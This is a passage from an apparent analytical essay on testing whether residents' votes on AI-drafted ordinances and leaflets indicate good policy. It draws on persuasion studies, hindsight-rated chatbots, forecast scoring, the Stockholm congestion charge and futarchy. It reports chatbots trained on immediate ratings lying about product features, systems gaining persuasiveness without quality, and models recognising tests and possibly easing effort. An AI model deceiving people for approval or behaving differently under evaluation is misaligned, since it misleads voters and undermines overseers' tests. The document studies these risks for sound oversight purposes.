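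The best-known criticism is that the effects fade. Ten months later, participants' views on the polarised proposals had moved most of the way back, and the remaining change was hard to distinguish from the control group's. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that some forgetting is normal once they return to their usual news and friends. That seems a fair answer for a consultation. The effects of balanced discussion faded here much as those of one-sided AI persuasion did in the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, so waiting to see whether support lasts is not a way to tell whether people heard good arguments or were misled.

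A city can ask a small group of residents to study a proposal, then send their conclusions to all 20,000 voters. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review*, by Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, examines a state programme that does this. About two dozen voters, chosen to resemble the electorate, spend five days examining one ballot measure and write a statement about it, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every registered voter. Gastil and colleagues found that reading one such statement, on a criminal justice measure, made voters more likely to oppose the measure. Before printing a panel's statement on the speed limit, the city could show it to half of a random sample of residents alongside the AI system's leaflet, and give the other half the leaflet alone. If support were much lower among those who read both, officials could ask the panel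 which of the leaflet's claims it had found unreliable.

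## Tests against known answers and later outcomes

To learn whether a leaflet has moved residents towards a good ordinance, the city needs votes on policies whose effects somebody has measured.

### Policies with known effects

Suppose the city collects 200 policies that other places have tried, 100 of them good and 100 bad by a stated standard. Officials hide the results and change the place names. The AI system writes a pitch for each policy, and a panel of residents votes on it. Other panels vote on the same policies after reading only a neutral summary. The counts below are invented.

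| What residents read | Good policies that win | Bad policies that win | Likelihood ratio of a win (95% range) | Probability of a good policy after a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's pitch | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.33 (1.1 to 1.6) | 57% |
| A neutral summary | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 2.33 (1.7 to 3.2) | 70% |

The last column starts from even odds. The pitches won 40 more votes than the summaries, and 30 of those 40 were for bad policies. This test gives the observer both win rates directly, unlike the tests that only vary the leaflet.

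The ranges depend on the number of policies. With 20 of each kind and the same win rates for the pitches, the likelihood ratio could be from about 0.9 to 2.0, so the city couldn't tell whether a win was evidence that a policy was good. Larger panels wouldn't fix this, although very small ones would add errors. For example, a panel of 100 would reject about a third of the policies that 52% of residents support.

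Officials assign the policies in this trial, but in real use the system chooses what to propose. The city could therefore also have the system choose 50 policies to propose. If 25 were good and 25 were bad, and 24 of the good ones and 23 of the bad ones won their votes, a win would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.04. The share of good policies among the 50 would also show how likely one of the system's proposals is to be good before the vote is taken into account.

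The closest existing experiment is the quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Each question had two possible answers, and either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, argued for one of them. The paper's accuracy figures give these likelihood ratios for one person's choice of an answer:

| Condition | Chose the answer when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
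|---|---|---|---|
| No persuader | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.4 |
| Human arguing for it | 78.0% | 37.6% | 2.1 |
| Claude arguing for it | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.8 |

Agreement with Claude was therefore weaker evidence than agreement with the humans. The difference was modest, perhaps because quiz takers often already knew the answer.

The experiment also gives a reason to show each resident only one or two pitches. Claude started about 13 percentage points more persuasive than the humans and lost about a point with each question, mostly when it was arguing for wrong answers. After people had confidently seen through it once, they followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. A resident who judged 20 pitches might become more distrustful than voters in a real campaign would be.

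The city should count false claims separately for good and bad policies. When Costello and colleagues had standard GPT-4o promote conspiracy theories, 22.8% of its checkable claims were false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against them. A fact-checker could have used that gap to tell which side was misleading people. When the researchers told the model to be accurate, the rates fell to 5.9% and 4.0%, a gap too small to be much help.

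### Where the answers could come from

Randomised trials are the best source of policies with known effects, and public registries list many trials before their results come out. The economist Eva Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used registries to test whether AI models could predict the results of economic studies. A model trained on the results would have had an unfair advantage, so Vivalt used only papers whose findings first appeared after the models' training data ended. Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they recalled, and they recalled some from papers excluded because their findings had appeared earlier.

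A city would need the same precaution. A system that remembered which policies had worked might argue better for those, and its wins in the trial would then look more informative than they are. The trial doesn't need to exclude skill at forecasting, because the system would have that skill in a real campaign too. The skill may be considerable. The typical error of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for a guess based on the average effect in the other papers.

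Known bad policies may be hard to find. Vivalt started with 100 candidate records, kept 36 papers, and found relatively few negative effects in them. The city would probably have to count a policy as bad if its benefits were too small to justify its cost, even if it did no harm. Small trials will misclassify some policies, which pulls the measured likelihood ratio towards 1. If good policies really win 90% of votes and bad ones 30%, but a tenth of each group belongs in the other, the city would measure a ratio of 2.3 instead of 3.

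AI forecasts could fill the gaps cheaply, but they are a poor substitute for known answers. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), which tests language models on vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden, warns that models may exaggerate an effect even when they predict it correctly in other respects, and that their average accuracy across studies is a poor guide to whether they will. At the least, the forecasts should not come from the model that wrote the pitches.

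Researchers can create as many bad policies as they want in a laboratory economy. In a game like the one in Democratic AI, they could run each rule with real players, record what the players earned, and then ask new players to vote after reading the AI system's pitch, which the original experiment didn't include. However, the stakes would be a few pounds and players would see the effects within the hour, so a good result wouldn't show that residents can judge a forecast about injuries two years away.

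### The same system before and after training

Developers can also test how training on votes has changed a system. They keep a copy from before the training, have both versions draft ordinances for the same problems, and ask residents to vote without knowing which version wrote each one. Engineers score the ordinances against a stated standard. If the trained version wins more votes but its ordinances score no better, this suggests that it has become more persuasive. Wen and colleagues found this pattern on tasks with known answers.

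The developers can check this by having each version write leaflets for the other's ordinances. Suppose these are the win rates:

| | Leaflets by the untrained version | Leaflets by the trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinances by the untrained version | 50% | 62% |
| Ordinances by the trained version | 52% | 65% |

Training raised wins by 15 percentage points. The new leaflets alone account for 12 of them and the new ordinances alone for 2.

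A small test can easily miss a real improvement in quality. If each version wrote 100 ordinances and the number of good ones rose from 50 to 60, chance could explain the difference. The developers would need about 400 ordinances from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. Residents may also have noticed a benefit that the engineers' standard left out, such as quieter streets.

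Liang and colleagues, whose theory of hindsight ratings came up earlier, tracked both approval and quality while they trained shopping chatbots. A simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask. Liang and colleagues scored the result as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
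- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid

When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training but the score fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In the other version of the training, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), customers rated the chatbot after finding out whether the product had the feature, and both satisfaction and the score rose.

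Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two chatbots. They rated their chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

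A vote held straight after the conversation couldn't have distinguished the two chatbots. Among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight, those who gave higher immediate ratings had usually made better purchases. Liang and colleagues found no significant connection between ratings and purchase quality for the other chatbot. So how a developer trains a system can determine whether approval of its work is evidence that the work is good.

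The models were small, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a much simpler question than what a speed limit will do. If a city trained its system on simulated years of traffic, the system could also learn to draft ordinances that do better in the simulation than they would on real streets.

### Predictions on record

The city can ask the system to register its predictions before the vote, then score them later. The predictions would have to be more specific than "safer streets", such as a 90% chance that injuries will fall by at least a fifth within two years, compared with similar streets that keep the old limit. Officials could draw lots to decide which streets get the limit first, so that a mild winter or a new junction would be unlikely to determine the score.

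One standard method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the system's best estimate is 60%. If it gives 60%, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If it gives 90% because confident forecasts attract votes, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33. Exaggeration therefore worsens the expected score, but this will influence the system only if the developer rewards good scores enough to outweigh the votes that exaggeration wins.

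One prediction is weak evidence of a forecaster's reliability, since even a forecaster whose 90% probabilities are correct will be wrong one time in ten. Suppose the system gives a range for each ordinance that should contain the result 80% of the time, but the ranges are too narrow and do so only 60% of the time. If the city treats 12 or fewer hits in 20 ordinances as a failure, it will fail this system 58% of the time and wrongly fail a system with correct ranges about 3% of the time. Today's models can give usable ranges. In Vivalt's study, their 80% ranges contained the results about as often as they should, and the ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict. Forecasts were also more accurate when the study plans were longer, which is a reason to require a detailed ordinance before asking for predictions.

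Someone other than the proposer should choose which outcomes to predict. A system that forecasts injuries but not effects on ambulances can get a perfect score even if its ordinance is bad. The city could also ask the system for a forecast before asking it for a leaflet. If the system forecasts a 10% fall in injuries and then writes a leaflet promising 25%, the city can spot the exaggeration without waiting two years for the results.

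### Pilots and second votes

Stockholm let voters experience a policy before they decided on it. From January to the end of July 2006, the city charged drivers to enter or leave the centre, and it held a referendum in September. *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing* describes this as the only case in which citizens decided on road pricing by referendum after experiencing a specific scheme.

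The transport researcher Jonas Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, tracks support for the city's congestion charge through six surveys. Support was 34% just before the trial and 53% after four months of it, and the charge won 53% of the referendum vote. By 2011 support had reached 68%. Edinburgh voted before its proposed charge had started, and a clear majority rejected it, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*. Transport & Environment is a campaign group, but the Stockholm surveys also suggest that the charge would have lost an early vote in that city. Voters may therefore reject a policy that they would choose to keep after trying it.

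In Stockholm, a standard traffic model had predicted that 16% fewer vehicles would enter or leave the centre during charging hours, and the actual fall was 20%. Drivers' survey answers were much less accurate, implying that they had cut their trips by 5% to 10% when private car trips had fallen by about 30%.

Eliasson found little support for the idea that people changed their minds because they saw the charge work. Belief in the charge's effects rose only slightly when it began, and by 2011 it was back to roughly its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Eliasson discusses other explanations, including a general dislike of change, which worked against the charge before it started and in its favour once people were used to it. News coverage also became more favourable, with positive articles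 rising from 3% to 42% of the total.

If people come to accept whatever they have lived with, they will favour bad policies as well as good ones in a second vote. In the earlier example, a second vote raised the probability that the speed limit was good from 53% to about 72%, because residents kept only 40% of bad limits. If familiarity led them to keep 65% of bad limits, the probability would rise only to 61%.

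Switching the policy off before the vote, as Stockholm did, may reduce this bias and lets engineers see whether the effects disappear too. An expiry date is similar, since the limit ends unless residents renew it. The city also has to decide who votes. Some towns around Stockholm held their own referendums, and when their votes are added to the city's, a majority opposed the charge. But only towns where polls already showed opposition had held referendums, so the combined count was no fairer a measure of the region's opinion than the city's vote alone.

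### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that betting markets, rather than voters, forecast the effects of policies. Under futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and people bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal becomes law when the betting clearly favours it. Traders who know little lose money and leave, and anyone who sees an error in the price can profit by correcting it. Hanson points to markets at Hewlett-Packard that consistently predicted printer sales better than the company's official forecasts.

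A city could use such bets to check a vote. One contract would pay $1 if injuries fell by a fifth within two years, with all bets cancelled if the ordinance failed. A second would pay $1 for the same result, with all bets cancelled if the ordinance passed. If the first traded at 60 cents and the second at 35, traders would consider that drop in injuries more likely with the ordinance than without it.

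That doesn't mean traders expect the ordinance to cause the progress. If councils that pass speed limits also tend to rebuild junctions, the first price would include the benefit of the rebuilding. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem remains even when the market makes the decision. In one example, a market decides which of two coins to flip. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The coin with the higher price is flipped and its contracts pay $1 for heads, while bets on the other coin are refunded. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B. If someone discovers that B always lands tails, its price will collapse, A will be flipped, and bets on B will be refunded. If B always lands heads, those bets will win.

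A user of the forecasting site Manifold set up this market, and the truth about coin B was due to come out a day before it closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders bid coin B up to about 90%. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices mislead, but says they do so only when new information arrives after the price forms and before the decision. Hanson proposes announcing the timing of a decision just before making it, letting insiders trade, and making some decisions at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) supports the last remedy, explaining that always choosing the option with the best forecast does not always reward honest forecasts, while a rule with some randomness can.

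Hanson's answer seems sound for a board that can decide the moment trading stops. It works less well when 20,000 residents decide, because their vote is new information. Suppose traders think the ordinance is 50% likely to be good, and that residents are three times as likely to pass it if it is good as if it is bad. A contract that pays $1 if the ordinance is good, and is void unless residents pass it, will trade at 75 cents. If the city also had a small chance of adopting the ordinance by lottery, a contract that was void unless that happened would trade at 50 cents. The difference between the two prices would show how strongly traders think a win is evidence that the ordinance is good.

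Traders would still need a reason to take part. According to the article on Manifold, money in a long-running bet could instead earn 4% a year in savings. Someone who thinks a 52-cent contract is worth 55 cents expects to gain about 6% over two years, less than the roughly 8% they would earn in savings, so the pricing error would remain.

### Disputed values, chosen indicators and recognised tests

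All these methods need a standard for what makes a policy good, and residents may not share one. Parents and delivery drivers could agree on every forecast of the speed limit's effects and still disagree about whether it is good. The city could calculate the likelihood ratio separately under each group's standard. If it were near 1.3 under both, the disagreement wouldn't matter much to the observer. If it were 2 under one and 0.8 under the other, the same win would be evidence for the ordinance by one standard and against it by the other. In a vote on assisted dying, much of the disagreement would be about questions that no later measurement could settle.

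Measured outcomes can also become less reliable when they are used as targets (Goodhart's law). Recorded injuries can fall without the roads becoming safer if the police stop recording minor ones or parents stop letting children cycle. Betting on outcomes makes the market price another target. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can raise the price that favours its proposal without creating matching value, and concludes that secure versions of futarchy need human reviewers. A city could take its injury figures from hospitals as well as the police, and have an independent auditor choose one further measure after the vote.

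The system may also behave differently in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether conversations came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model in each company's family did best. A system that recognised the trial of known policies as a test might put less effort into arguing for the bad ones. If bad policies won 60 of 100 votes in the trial but 75 of 100 in real campaigns, the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.33 to 1.07.

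A model that recognises a test does not necessarily act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied. Still, the city could make its trial harder to recognise by mixing the known policies into the system's everyday drafting work, with the same forms, deadlines and style of request. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed signs of thinking it was being tested much more often in standard tests than in real use, while in simulations of ordinary use the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.
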